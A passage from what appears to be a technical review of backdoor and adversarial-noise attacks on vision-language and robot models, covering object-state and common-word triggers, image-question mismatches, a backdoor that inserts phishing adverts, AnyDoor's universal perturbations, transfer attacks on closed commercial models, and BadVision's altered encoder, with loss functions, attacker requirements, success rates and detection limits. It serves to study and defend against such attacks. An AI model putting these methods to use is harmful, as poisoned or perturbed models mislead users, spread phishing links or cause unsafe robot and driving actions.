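and learns to predict the direction A − ε. For scenes that contain the trigger, the attacker substitutes a harmful action A* and trains the model towards A* − ε, but only for small values of τ. These early steps determine the general course of the movement, so an error there carries through to the end. In the subtler version, A* is the correct action plus a small constant offset, and the gripper closes just beside the object it should pick up. A further loss term keeps the speed of the movement close to normal.

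The triggers included an inverted cup, an open drawer, a potted plant and a person in a plaid shirt. With five of every fifty demonstrations poisoned, the attack succeeded between 57.8% and 100% of the time across four sets of simulated tasks. An attack counted as successful if the robot failed its task, but robots also fail some tasks without being attacked. On the hardest set, the model with the offset failed 17.2% of tasks without a trigger and 64.4% with an object-state trigger, a gap of about 47 points. The way successes were counted is also puzzling, because the attack success rate for a control model that never learned the backdoor is listed as 0% on that set, although the model failed 15.6% of the ordinary tasks.

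An object's state can be harder to plant as a trigger than a patch. An and colleagues adapted an older attack, BadVLA, which pushes the model's internal vectors for triggered and clean scenes apart. It succeeded at least 95% of the time with a block of white pixels but only 11.2% to 68.9% of the time with object-state triggers, probably because the model has learned to treat an upright cup and an inverted one as nearly the same. FlowHijack did far better on two of the four task sets, though its fixed-pose version did slightly worse than BadVLA on the hardest set. The tests on a real robot arm are less informative because the paper describes two cases in detail but gives no success rates.

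### Words that users type anyway

*Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a common word in a search query as the trigger. In the main experiments, the user gives a CLIP-based system a picture and a sentence describing how the desired picture should differ from it. Whenever the sentence contains "flower", the backdoored system is supposed to return a picture of Hello Kitty.

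Unlike a made-up trigger word, a common one also appears in clean training examples, which work against the attack by teaching the model the correct response. The strongest version of the attack avoids this by changing the target of every example that contains the word. In one dataset, this meant altering 116 of 28,225 examples, about 0.4%, and Hello Kitty then ranked first for 98.63% of the queries that mentioned flowers.

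The attack weakened quickly as more unaltered examples remained. Hello Kitty appeared among the first five results 99.54% of the time after the attacker changed all 116 examples, and 73.52% after they changed 70 and left 46 unaltered. When the attacker left the dataset intact and added 70 altered copies of existing examples, the rate was 56.62%. When the additions instead used 70 new queries written by ChatGPT, it was 2.28%. A merchant who controls the whole dataset can therefore plant this backdoor much more easily than an outsider who can only add to it.

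An attack may need only a few altered examples. In a test on medical questions, only 10 of 4,919 training questions contained the word "gray". Changing the answers to all ten produced a success rate of 99.55%, and changing five produced 46.49%. But the original test data had only about 20 questions with the word, so the researchers expanded the set to 312 by inserting words and substituting synonyms.

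Zhang and colleagues point out that a very high success rate could make users suspicious, so they add faint optimized noise to the poisoned training images. Noise that makes the image less useful for predicting the target makes the model rely more on the word, and noise that makes the image more useful reduces that reliance. The second kind could lower the share of flower queries whose first ten results include Hello Kitty from 100% to 5.21%. The user's own picture needs no noise, but the attacker has to control the fine-tuning as well as the data.

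### Questions that don't fit the picture

*Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a contradiction between the image and the question as its trigger. In one example, the picture shows a cat in a green tie. When asked what colour tie the cat is wearing, a clean LLaVA model and a backdoored one both output "green". When asked about the dog's tie, the clean model still outputs "green", but the backdoored one outputs "Bomb". Neither the picture nor the question is unusual on its own.

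This attacker only needs to contribute training data. The researchers changed the colour or object named in a question, or edited the picture, so that the two no longer matched, and used three other models to check the mismatch. They added 250 of these poisoned examples to 5,000 clean ones and fine-tuned four open models with 2 to 11 billion parameters on the combined data. The reported success rate was at least 99.2% for altered questions and between 91.0% and 98.6% for edited pictures.

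These figures use a generous definition. Most test items had several contradictory versions, and the attack counted as successful if any one of them produced the target word. If an item had five versions and each worked half the time independently, the reported rate would be

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%.

The paper also defines a stricter measure, which counts every attempt and rises with the amount of poisoned data, but its main results use the lenient one. The attack was also erratic with less training data. For one version on Qwen2-VL-7B, the success rate was 47.2% with 1,000 clean examples, 35.9% with 3,000 and 99.9% with 5,000.

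### Subjects that come up in the answer

The trigger can also appear in the model's own reply. In *Shadow-Activated Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yin, Ye and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who uploads a photograph of cows beside a road. The model answers a question about the cows normally. When the user asks what else is visible, it mentions parked cars, calls them BMWs and adds an advertisement with a phishing link. The backdoor activates only when the answer discusses the cars, even though they were in the photograph from the start.

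The attacker distributes a ready-made model, fine-tuned on conversations about 400 images. Ordinary fine-tuning often put the advertisement in the wrong place, because the slogan has little connection with the sentence before it. Yin and colleagues therefore changed the loss for poisoned replies to

L = L(answer) − c · A,

where A is the attention that the model pays to the brand and the object at the point where the slogan begins, and c is a positive constant. The extra term rewards the model for connecting the slogan with the object. On LLaVA-7B, with cars as the subject and a phishing link in the slogan, it raised the success rate from 81.8% to 96.9%. It also reduced the number of advertisements in replies that didn't mention cars from 37 out of 280 to none out of 271.

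The method worked on four other general models and on LLaVA-Med, a medical model, where a mention of pneumonia or a collapsed lung made the model advertise a fake treatment. Yin and colleagues present the method as a threat to long conversations, but their main test set consists of separate pairs of images and questions, so it provides little evidence of how the backdoor behaves after twenty turns.

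### What the attacker still has to do

In all these attacks, the hard part comes before deployment. The attack by Zhong and colleagues only requires getting poisoned data into the training set, whereas the driving, robot and advertising attacks require the attacker to train a model and persuade someone to use it. After deployment, a shopper can trigger a backdoor by typing an everyday word, and a child can trigger one by carrying a balloon. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a colour-blind user who triggers their backdoor by naming the wrong colour.

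Whether an attacker benefits from a trigger that ordinary inputs can contain depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who spreads phishing links benefits from every activation, so a common subject such as cars makes a good trigger. Someone who wants one particular car to crash needs a rare trigger and has to make it appear at the right moment, for example by leaving a football in the road. This attacker doesn't have to alter the camera image but still has to deliver the trigger.

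### Is there anything to find?

Most detectors look for something out of place, such as an odd patch, an improbable word or a small pixel change that makes the model misbehave. A balloon used as a trigger is ordinary in a street scene, and it remains recognizable after a filter blurs or compresses the image. Yin and colleagues argue that input filters cannot stop their attack because the user's image and question are both clean. Their argument is persuasive, but they did not test a filter.

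The argument applies only to the input. The attack leaves evidence in the training data, where an ordinary question about a tie has the answer "Bomb" and the same phishing link recurs in conversations about hundreds of photographs. Attackers can make these answers less conspicuous. Ni and colleagues vary the wording to suit each scene, and Zhang and colleagues report that a filter based on image-text similarity could not separate poisoned examples from clean ones. However, Zhang and colleagues ran that test with the word "tank" and a target picture chosen to resemble a tank top. Their main experiments paired flowers with Hello Kitty, a pairing that a filter or a human reviewer would probably notice more easily.

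Clean fine-tuning should also work better against a common trigger than against a patch, because many ordinary examples mention flowers or cars and give the normal answer. When Zhang and colleagues continued training on clean data, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to about 10%. The advertising backdoor also weakened as Yin and colleagues added more ordinary conversations. By contrast, Zhong and colleagues' backdoor still succeeded more than 80% of the time on every model after fine-tuning on 500 clean examples, perhaps because clean questions seldom contradict their pictures. The experiments used different models and amounts of clean data, so the comparison is only suggestive. Attackers can also make a backdoor harder to remove by adding optimized noise to the poisoned training images, which kept the flower backdoor's success rate above 60%.

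### Accidental activation

A backdoor can expose itself in two ways. It can fire when the trigger is absent, which is a false activation, or it can work exactly as intended on an innocent user's input. If f is the share of inputs that contain the trigger, s the success rate on those inputs and r the false activation rate on the rest, the attacker's output appears in a fraction

q = f · s + (1 − f) · r

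of all uses. Papers often report r, and the results vary widely.

| Attack | Inputs without the trigger | False activation |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, Ni and colleagues | Real-world driving data | 0.3% |
| Object mismatch, Zhong and colleagues | Questions about objects that match the picture | 0–1.1% |
| Colour mismatch, Zhong and colleagues | Questions about colours that match the picture | 0–6.8% |
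| Advertising, Yin and colleagues | Replies that don't mention the object | 0–20.6% |
| Advertising, Yin and colleagues | Everyday images that don't contain the object | 0–4.7% |

The figures for mismatches come from models trained with two poisoned examples for every hundred clean ones. InstructBLIP-7B had the worst result in the table, inserting the brand or the slogan into 41 of 199 replies that had nothing to do with cars. LLaVA-7B made no such errors in the same test, so the error rate depends heavily on the model. Attackers can reduce these errors by adding correctly matched examples to the training data. For the colour backdoor on LLaVA, this cut false activations from over 4% to under 0.5%, while the success rate stayed above 85%.

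For a common trigger, though, f matters more than r. In the fashion dataset that Zhang and colleagues used, the trigger was "red", and 491 of 6,016 validation queries contained it. The backdoor put Hello Kitty among the first ten results for 97.8% of those queries, so q was about 8%. A tester who tried 36 random queries would have a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor work at least once. If q were 0.3%, the tester would need about 1,000 queries for the same chance. The paper's figures for normal performance don't reflect this, because the researchers first removed every query that contained the trigger word.

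Accidental activation is therefore a serious problem for an attacker who picks a common trigger and a bizarre output. It matters less if the output looks plausible, because a shopper may not question a slightly irrelevant product, and a user may take an advertisement for part of the service. The attacker can also lower s, as Zhang and colleagues do with noise, or choose a trigger rarer than a colour word. Either choice makes the backdoor less useful, and innocent users will seldom supply a rare trigger.

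### Tests that vary the content

Testers should also be able to find a rule tied to meaning by changing the meaning of an input and keeping everything else the same. In An and colleagues' experiments, the robot usually failed when the cup was inverted, and it still failed more than 95% of the time when they moved the cup or changed its size from half to double. With the cup upright or on its side, the robot failed about 10% of the time. Anyone who ran the same comparison would see that the robot's success depended on the orientation of a cup that was irrelevant to its task.

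Testers don't know in advance which ordinary object or word to try. The search is still much easier than guessing a patch, because there are only so many everyday objects and common words. A team could place 1,000 objects in a simulated scene one at a time, or group a shop's search queries by word and look for a product that keeps appearing with one of them. The work grows quickly if the trigger combines two things, since 1,000 objects form 499,500 pairs. It also grows if the model's misbehaviour resembles its ordinary mistakes, because testers then need repeated runs to tell a triggered failure from a random one.

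Coverage also matters for mismatches. A tester checking whether a model invents things would naturally ask about objects that aren't in the picture, and could set off Zhong and colleagues' object backdoor without knowing it existed. The same questions would often miss the colour version, because when the researchers trained a model on one kind of contradiction and tested it with the other, the success rate ranged from under 1% to about 21%. They didn't try contradictions about shape, number or position, so a test suite built around their two examples could miss a backdoor that uses any of those.

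## Global perturbations against an unmodified model

Patches, words and everyday objects act as triggers only after someone has tampered with the training data or the weights. A universal perturbation works on an unmodified model, but on its own it misleads the model all the time, so users would soon notice. AnyDoor avoids this by making the perturbation take full effect only when the question contains a chosen word.

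### Why one pattern can work on many images

The simplest explanation for the universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found begins with a model that only multiplies and adds. Suppose a classifier gives an image x the score w · x for some class, where w contains one weight for each colour value. Adding a pattern u changes the score to

w · (x + u) = w · x + w · u.

The second term doesn't contain x, so the pattern shifts the score by the same amount whatever the picture shows. Within a budget of ε, the attacker gets the largest increase by moving every colour value by the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The shift is then

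w · u = ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ|.

Each contribution is tiny, but an image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 of them, and they all shift the score in the same direction. With random noise of equal strength, about half of them shift it in the opposite direction. If all the weights had the same size, random noise would typically shift the score about 580 (√338,688) times less. A model can therefore cope well with a grainy photograph and still fail on an equally faint pattern computed to change its score.

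Real vision encoders are not linear, but they behave almost linearly for small changes around any one image:

E(x + u) ≈ E(x) + J(x)u,

where J(x) is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives at x. The effect of the noise now depends on the image. One pattern works on many images to the extent that J(x)u points in a similar direction for most of them. Optimizing on several images at once favours responses that the images share over quirks of a single picture.

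Noise computed for one image usually fails on others. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) tested this on models that classify tissue samples. Noise computed for a single image left accuracy on unseen images at 95.00%. Noise computed for a whole class of tissue cut accuracy on that class from 97.37% to 1.42% on the images used to compute it, and to 29.80% on new ones.

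*CaptionFool* (2026) calls patterns that work across both images and architectures "doubly universal". *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) links transfer between models to perturbations that line up with a model's weights, and cites research that found similar perturbations in related architectures. The linear example suggests why this happens, since the same u gives a large push to both models if they have learned similar weights.

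### AnyDoor's two-part objective

AnyDoor needs one pattern that does two jobs. Let F₀ be the unmodified model, T(q) the question q with the trigger word added, and y* the sentence that the attacker wants. For every image and question, the pattern u should ideally satisfy

F₀(x + u, q) = F₀(x, q), and

F₀(x + u, T(q)) = y*.

These resemble the two conditions for a planted backdoor, but the same unmodified model appears throughout. The noise does the work that altered weights would otherwise do. No pattern is likely to satisfy both conditions for every input, so the attacker takes K pairs of images and questions and looks for the u that minimizes

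(1/K) Σₖ [ a · L( F₀(xₖ + u, T(qₖ)), y* ) + b · L( F₀(xₖ + u, qₖ), F₀(xₖ, qₖ) ) ],

where L measures how far one answer is from another. The first term penalizes the noise if the model fails to produce the target when the trigger word is present. The second penalizes it if the model's answer to an ordinary question changes. The constants a and b set the balance between the two.

The second term compares the model's answer to the perturbed image with its answer to the clean image, so the attacker doesn't need to know the correct answer to any of the questions.

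Noise in an image can make a model change its answer when the question contains a trigger word. In LLaVA-1.5, the vision encoder never receives the question, so its output for a noisy image is the same with or without the trigger word. The word can affect the answer only in the language model, which processes the image vectors and the question together. The attacker therefore has to optimize the noise through the whole model, searching for image vectors that leave most answers unchanged but change the answer when the trigger word is present.

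Lu and colleagues use the image to prepare the behaviour because an attacker can change pixels much more freely than words. They use text for the trigger because it is easier to time: someone can type a trigger word into a robot's instructions at the chosen moment, whereas it is harder to get a printed patch in front of the robot's camera just then.

The resulting rule is not very precise. In one test, a perturbation computed for the trigger "SUDO" produced the exact target 89.5% of the time, and it still worked 59.5% of the time when the trigger was in lower case. Success also depends on the target. A short insult worked 90.0% of the time, but a function call for deleting a user's account worked only 46.5% of the time. The average over ten random combinations of trigger and target was 65.1%. The function call would be the most dangerous of these outputs if software acted on the model's answers.

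### What the attacker needs

AnyDoor has four requirements:

- The model's gradients, which show how each colour value affects the loss. To compute them, the attacker needs the weights of the model or a close substitute.
- Some sample images with questions. The main experiments used 40 or 80 pairs to compute the noise and 200 others to test it. A larger sample helped in one series of tests, where success rose from 89.5% with 40 pairs to 98.5% with 160.
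- Control of the image channel, since the noise has to be on every image that the model receives.
- A way to get the trigger word into a question, which is easy for an attacker who is also a user.

The third requirement is probably the hardest to meet against somebody else's system. Lu and colleagues propose sticking the pattern onto a robot's camera, so that it overlays whatever the camera records, but they describe their demonstrations as mainly conceptual. They also added the perturbation digitally to video frames and showed examples in which it kept working as the scene changed. Neither demonstration shows how well a printed pattern would work as light and focus change.

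AnyDoor touches neither the training data nor the weights, so an audit of either will find nothing. If a defender discovers the trigger word and blocks it, the attacker can respond quickly by choosing another word and computing a new pattern, though they must then get that pattern onto the camera. An attacker who had planted a backdoor would have to poison the model again.

The drawback of this flexibility, which a planted backdoor avoids, is that the noise is on every image and changes some answers to innocent questions. Lu and colleagues tested this with a visible border on BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which tend to give very short answers. Without the trigger word, only 60.5% of BLIP-2's answers and 73.0% of InstructBLIP's matched the reference exactly, though some of the others may have been equally good in different words. An operator who regularly put the same questions to a system through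 its own camera might notice the change without finding the trigger.

### How faint is the noise?

AnyDoor's visible versions work better than its less visible ones. The table gives the share of triggered questions for which LLaVA-1.5 produced the exact target sentence, with 40 sample pairs. VQAv2 and SVIT contain natural photographs, and the third set contains images generated by DALL-E 3.

| Perturbation | VQAv2 | SVIT | DALL-E 3 |
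|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image noise, 32/255 | 52.5% | 61.5% | 72.5% |
| Whole-image noise, 48/255 | 56.5% | 77.5% | 90.5% |
| Four corner patches, 32 pixels wide | 3.0% | 65.0% | 85.0% |
| Border, six pixels wide | 89.5% | 95.0% | 95.5% |

On VQAv2, the whole-image noise worked about half the time with a budget of 32/255, four times the 8/255 common in work on imperceptible attacks. A plainly visible border six pixels wide, which covers about 7% of a 336 by 336 pixel image, worked nine times out of ten.

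The border has two likely advantages over whole-image noise. Its pixels can take any colour, while the noise has to stay within its budget. The border also replaces the part of the picture beneath it, so the model receives the same frame every time, while the noise has to work when mixed with a different photograph each time.

More samples or stronger noise can make up some of the difference. With 80 pairs and a budget of 48/255, whole-image noise reached 84.0% on VQAv2. But the results are erratic. Doubling the sample from 40 to 80 pairs at 32/255 raised the rate on VQAv2 by five points but lowered it on SVIT from 61.5% to 45.0%.

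The evidence for other models also comes mostly from visible perturbations. On the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the border succeeded exactly as often as on the smaller version, while the success rate of whole-image noise at 48/255 fell from 56.5% to 45.0%. With a shorter target to suit the models' style, the border succeeded 70.5% of the time on InstructBLIP and 42.5% on BLIP-2. Corner patches succeeded 43.0% of the time on MiniGPT-4. All of these models date from 2023.

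AnyDoor therefore shows that an attacker can get backdoor-like behaviour from an unmodified model, but gives much weaker evidence that they can do so invisibly. How much visibility matters depends on the setting. A person uploading a photograph would probably wonder about a strip of coloured noise around it, whereas there may be nobody looking at a robot's camera images.

### Faint noise on clean encoders

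Liu and Zhang tested how much an attacker could achieve with universal noise alone, without BadVision's altered encoder, at the stricter budget of 8/255. They adapted an existing method that fits noise to one image so that it produced a single pattern for all images, and applied it to clean copies of the CLIP and EVA encoders. LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 then wrote captions from the encoders' output. A caption counted as a success if it contained the main idea of the target picture, such as a cat lying on a carpet.

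| Source of the images | CLIP, with LLaVA-1.5 | EVA, with MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 21% | 3% |
| Flickr30k | 10% | 0% |
| VizWiz | 53% | 1% |
| GQA | 15% | 3% |
| VQAv2 | 26% | 3% |

The noise moved CLIP's output toward the target. The average cosine similarity between the vectors for a noisy image and those for the target, where 1 means they point the same way, rose from about 0.29 to 0.56. In most cases this wasn't enough to change what LLaVA described. On EVA the similarity hardly rose. On COCO, for example, it went from 0.506 to 0.542.

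The VizWiz result stands out, perhaps because many of the photographs, which were taken by blind people, are blurred or badly framed and so had less content to counteract the noise. Liu and Zhang call the universal attack ineffective. That is fair for EVA and for LLaVA's benchmark scores, which stayed stable under the noise, but too strong for CLIP in general. A success rate of 10% to 53% would be useful to anyone who can submit many images and needs only some of them to work.

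The test may also underestimate what such noise can do, because the researchers adapted the method themselves as a comparison for their own attack and had little reason to look for its strongest version.

Even so, the figures fit a wider pattern. Attackers want noise that is faint, works on any image and needs no change to the model, and the attack is far easier if they give up any one of these. With an altered encoder, BadVision's faint universal noise succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in the same test. AnyDoor's border works across images without changing the model, but it is visible. Noise computed separately for each image can be faint and needs no change to the model, but the attacker has to repeat the computation every time.

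The approximation E(x + u) ≈ E(x) + J(x)u helps to explain this. The noise has to move the encoder's output from whatever the image shows to the target, and a small ε limits how far the output can move. A pattern fitted to one image can be tailored to J(x) for that image, while a universal pattern can use only what many images have in common. Altering the encoder changes J so that the same faint noise moves the output further.

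### Models whose weights are secret

AnyDoor and the test on clean encoders both assume that the attacker has the model's weights. Jiang and colleagues distinguish these full-access attacks from restricted-access attacks, in which the attacker either queries the target model or computes noise on a public substitute, usually CLIP, and hopes that it transfers. Using CLIP to attack a closed commercial model therefore depends on whether noise that misleads CLIP also misleads that model.

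Noise fitted to one image can now clearly fool models whose weights the attacker doesn't have. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three versions of CLIP to compute noise that would make CLIP's encoding of a photograph resemble that of a different, target picture. They then asked other models to describe the altered photograph. A language model scored how similar each description was to a description of the target, and a score above 0.5 out of 1 counted as a success. Across GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, the average success rate was 47.7% at 8/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 81.4% at 16/255. Without Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, which have public weights, the average was 50.5% at 8/255 and about 81% at 16/255.

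The same noisy image also misled the models when they answered questions about it. Across the six models, accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. This result updates earlier research, cited in Jiang and colleagues' 2025 survey, which found that adversarial images seriously damaged captions but only slightly affected question answering.

Nie and colleagues offer an explanation for the transfer. They fed 1,000 captioned photographs to CLIP and to two open multimodal models, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5, and compared how each model's internal vectors arranged the photographs relative to one another. Several late layers of CLIP had arrangements similar to those in the other models, and the final layer, which most earlier attacks had used, was not always the closest match. Their attack targets a group of late layers, so it relies less on features specific to CLIP's final layer.

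Each of these noise patterns is specific to one photograph. In *Make Anything Match Your Target*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different team from AnyDoor's, tried the harder version, in which a single pattern has to make a closed model describe any image as the target. For each of 100 target pictures, they computed a pattern from 20 photographs on public encoders and tested it on 30 others. They give 16/255 as an example of the budget in their definition of the attack.

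On the unseen photographs, the pattern succeeded 61.7% of the time with GPT-4o, 56.7% with Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% with Claude. The team also built a plain universal perturbation for comparison, which succeeded 38.0%, 36.8% and 8.7% of the time. The improvement came from three changes. The new method compares the noisy image with several crops of the target instead of one, concentrates on the parts of the image it can bring close to the target, and starts from a pattern that already suits many targets.

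Methods designed for single images failed almost completely when the researchers reused the noise on other images. Against GPT-4o, one of these methods, FOA-Attack, succeeded 93.0% of the time on the photographs for which it had computed the noise and 3.3% of the time on new ones. In one example where the target was a cat, the noise had exploited shadows in the original photograph that were missing from the next photograph.

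The number of photographs used to compute the pattern makes a large difference. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the success rate on those photographs and the second is the rate on new ones.

| Photographs used | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0% / 9.0% | 85.0% / 9.0% |
| 5 | 98.0% / 27.0% | 90.0% / 25.0% |
| 10 | 87.0% / 42.3% | 89.0% / 40.0% |
| 20 | 85.5% / 61.7% | 75.5% / 56.7% |

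Noise fitted to only two photographs can depend on details that they happen to share. Fitting it to twenty makes it fit the originals less well but work much more often on photographs the attacker has never seen. The success rate on new photographs was still rising at twenty, so using more might raise it further.

For these rates, the team counted any similarity score above 0.3 as a success, which is a more lenient test than the one used for the single-image results. GPT-4o's average score on unseen photographs was only 0.27. The team also gave each target three keywords and checked how many appeared in the description. The noise often brought some element of the target into GPT-4o's description but seldom the whole scene, with at least one keyword appearing in 52.0% of cases, at least two in 34.5% and all three in 9.9%.

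Claude's resistance may not carry over to later versions, because a result for one generation of a commercial model is a poor guide to the next. M-Attack, another method for single images, succeeded only 14.5% of the time with the Claude model that Lu, Yu and colleagues tested. Nie and colleagues found that it succeeded 42.8% of the time with Claude 4.6, even though they used the stricter threshold. With OpenAI's models, its success rate fell from 91.2% with GPT-4o to 29.1% with GPT-5.4, though the stricter threshold must account for some of that drop.

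*LAMP* (2026) extends universal noise to models that compare several images at once. The noise pattern has a budget of 12/255 and is computed from 17,000 examples and an open model whose weights stay frozen. The aim is only to make the model give wrong answers, which is easier than making it describe a chosen scene.

The newer work therefore weakens one conclusion from the test on clean encoders. An attacker without access to the weights can use universal noise at about 16/255 to mislead some closed models more than half the time, by a lenient measure. The newer work doesn't show that this works reliably at 8/255, where even noise tailored to each photograph failed about half the time.

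These attacks on closed models also lack AnyDoor's trigger word. The attackers compute their noise on public encoders, which process images without the user's question, so they can't optimize the noise to act only when the question contains a certain word. To do that, they would also need a substitute for the language model, and the dependence on the word would have to transfer from the substitute to the target's language model. Without a trigger, the noise affects every image that carries it. This suits someone who uploads their own pictures and wants a model to misread them all. On a robot's camera, the noise would make the robot misdescribe its surroundings from the start, giving its owner reason to inspect the lens.

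## Invisible noise in a planted backdoor

At a budget of 8/255, universal noise shifts a clean CLIP encoder's output towards a chosen picture, but usually not far enough to make LLaVA describe that picture. An attacker who can also alter the encoder can train it so that the noise shifts its output far enough, which turns the noise into a noise trigger. The altered encoder responds to this trigger much more strongly than the original does, but the two produce nearly the same output for photographs without the noise.

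### The patch attack that came first

The idea of hiding a backdoor in a shared encoder began with image classifiers. Developers often download an encoder and train a small classifier on its output. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes an attacker who takes a clean encoder, changes its weights and republishes it. Classifiers built on the altered encoder then label any image containing a certain patch as a class the attacker chose, such as "stop sign". The attacker needs some unlabelled images and at least one picture of the target class, but no access to the developer's data.

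Training brings the output for images with the patch close to the output for the picture of a stop sign, while keeping the output for clean images close to the original encoder's. In one test by Jia and colleagues, a traffic-sign classifier classified 99% of images with the patch as the attacker intended. Accuracy on clean images fell by no more than 1% in most of their experiments.

This is fairly easy with a classifier, because the output only has to fall within the region the classifier assigns to stop signs. To make a multimodal model describe a particular scene, an attacker needs much finer control over the output.

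### How BadVision divides the work

Liu and Zhang designed BadVision for this harder case. The attacker picks a target picture x*, for example a cat lying on a carpet, and works in two stages. In the first stage the encoder E₀ stays as its developer released it. The attacker searches for a single noise pattern Δ that moves all sorts of images towards the target:

minimize −average of cos( E₀(x + Δ), E₀(x*) ), with ‖Δ‖ ≤ 8/255.

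In the second stage the noise stays fixed and the weights change. The attacker trains an altered encoder E to minimize

−average of [ cos( E(x + Δ), E₀(x*) ) + λ₁ cos( E(x), E₀(x) ) + λ₂ cos( E(x + δ), E₀(x + δ) ) ],

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. The first term completes the move to the target, and the second preserves the encoder's output on clean images.

The third term trains the encoder to process images containing a decoy pattern, δ, as the original encoder would. An encoder that has learned to respond to one faint pattern tends to become oversensitive to others, and a detector can search for that oversensitivity. The attacker finds δ by running a similar search during training. The search penalizes decoys that resemble the real trigger, because training the encoder to ignore those would weaken the backdoor.

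BadCLIP also starts from an optimized trigger, but the attacker then uses poisoned captions to link it to the target. When Liu and Zhang tried BadCLIP and an older poisoning attack on two CLIP encoders, the similarity between triggered images and the target picture rose by no more than about 0.03. A caption such as "a cat on a carpet" leaves out the cat's markings and the camera angle, so training on captions gives the attacker little control over such details.

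### Why the weights have to change less

Like BadCLIP's optimized patch, BadVision's noise gives the training a head start that an arbitrary white square doesn't. A single layer that multiplies its input z by a matrix W shows why this matters. If the layer's output has to become v*, the smallest change to the matrix that achieves this has the size

‖ΔW‖ = ‖v* − Wz‖ / ‖z‖.

The necessary change is proportional to the remaining distance, so noise that covers half the distance halves the change. Real encoders have many layers and must also process clean images as before, so the formula gives only the general idea.

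Liu and Zhang tried universal noise with much the same aim on clean encoders, and its effect on CLIP suggests how much BadVision's noise achieves before the encoder's weights are altered. It reduced the angle between the image and target vectors from about 73 degrees to 56. The finished BadVision encoder reached a similarity of 0.85, or an angle of about 32 degrees. If BadVision's first stage gets about as far as that noise did, the noise accounts for 17 degrees of the 41-degree reduction and the altered weights for the other 24.

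In the paper's supplement, Liu and Zhang report that versions of the attack without an optimized trigger reached a similarity of only 0.66 after training, which supports the value of the first stage.

### What the attacker needs

BadVision's requirements differ from those of a data-poisoning attack, because the attacker does all the training before the victim gets involved:

- The weights of the encoder, which are public for both CLIP and EVA.
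- A target picture and a set of ordinary images. Liu and Zhang used 5,000 from PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs. These don't have to resemble the encoder's original training data or anything the victim will use. About 500 images were enough to keep the encoder's normal behaviour stable, but the attack needed more to combine a strong effect with evasion of a detector.
- A victim who adopts the altered encoder, or a complete multimodal model that contains it.
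- A way to get the noise into an image that the model will process.

The attacker doesn't need to know which language model the victim will connect to the encoder. When Liu and Zhang moved the altered encoder from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 to the 13-billion-parameter version, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time with no further backdoor training. A backdoor in the language model would not carry over, because the two versions have different language models.

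The last requirement may be harder to meet than the laboratory results suggest. Websites often resize and compress pictures, which Liu and Zhang acknowledge can destroy the trigger. The attack is therefore most plausible when the attacker can upload a file directly to the system.

### Noise against a white patch

Liu and Zhang compared BadVision with their own adaptation of BadEncoder. They gave the two triggers the same L1 norm, which is the sum of the changes to all the colour values. Changing every value in an image by 8/255 gives the same total as turning about 3% of a black image white, or a square of about 60 by 60 pixels in an image 336 pixels wide.

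The table covers 10,000 images from five datasets. The second-to-last column gives the cosine similarity between triggered images and the target, and the last column gives the cosine similarity between the altered and original encoders' outputs for clean images.

| Encoder and attack | Success rate | Triggered image to target | Clean image, altered to original encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, BadEncoder | 0–4% | 0.58–0.59 | 0.54–0.56 |
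| CLIP, BadVision | 100% | 0.85–0.86 | 0.95 |
| EVA, BadEncoder | 99–100% | 0.72 | 0.85–0.88 |
| EVA, BadVision | 98–99% | 0.76–0.77 | 0.85–0.88 |

The final column shows that BadEncoder had damaged the CLIP encoder, so noise's win there is less decisive than it looks. LLaVA's caption score on clean COCO photographs fell from 91.2 to 3.5, and no developer would keep such an encoder. When shown a bus at a bus stop with the patch added, the model described a black and white photo of a dark area. Liu and Zhang suggest that CLIP, which has less capacity than EVA, couldn't learn the patch while keeping its normal function.

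Better training settings might have avoided the collapse, since Jia and colleagues reported high success with CLIP's image encoder when the victim was a classifier. However, Prodhan and colleagues also list a 0% success rate for BadEncoder on BLIP-2, along with nearly useless captions for clean images, so the problem isn't confined to one experiment. Both failures involve BadEncoder, which wasn't designed for models that write text, so they don't show that every patch would fail on CLIP.

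On EVA, the patch worked as well as the noise, and both attacks preserved normal behaviour equally well. Universal noise hardly moved a clean EVA encoder's output towards the target, so the altered weights had to produce nearly all of the shift with either trigger. This may explain why the noise did no better than the patch. The noise is still harder to see than the patch, and Liu and Zhang found BadVision's encoders much harder to detect than BadEncoder's.

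### What the victim would notice

LLaVA answered questions about clean images almost as well with BadVision's encoder as with the original, with 78.4% accuracy on VQAv2 compared with 78.5%. Caption quality dropped a little more, with the COCO score falling from 91.2 to 86.6. A developer who measured both encoders might notice that drop, but could easily attribute it to some difference in training.

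Adding the noise to the images reduced accuracy on VQAv2 to 35.1%. This figure overstates how much the model could still use the original images, because more than a third of the questions across VQAv2 and GQA had only two possible answers. The model answered 54% of those correctly, which is close to chance, and 14.73% of the open-ended questions.

Because the false picture enters through the encoder, the model can answer follow-up questions about it consistently, which it can't do when an attack inserts a fixed sentence into the answer. In one example, a version of LLaVA received a street scene containing a red traffic light, with the noise added. Asked whether to keep driving, it described a clear, tree-lined road and answered yes.

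Liu and Zhang also built a version with no target, which moves the output for noisy images away from the correct one. It took two hours to train instead of eight. With the noise present, LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 77.6% to 0.5%. An attacker who only wants a robot to fail could choose this version, although an operator would notice total failure sooner than a plausible wrong description.

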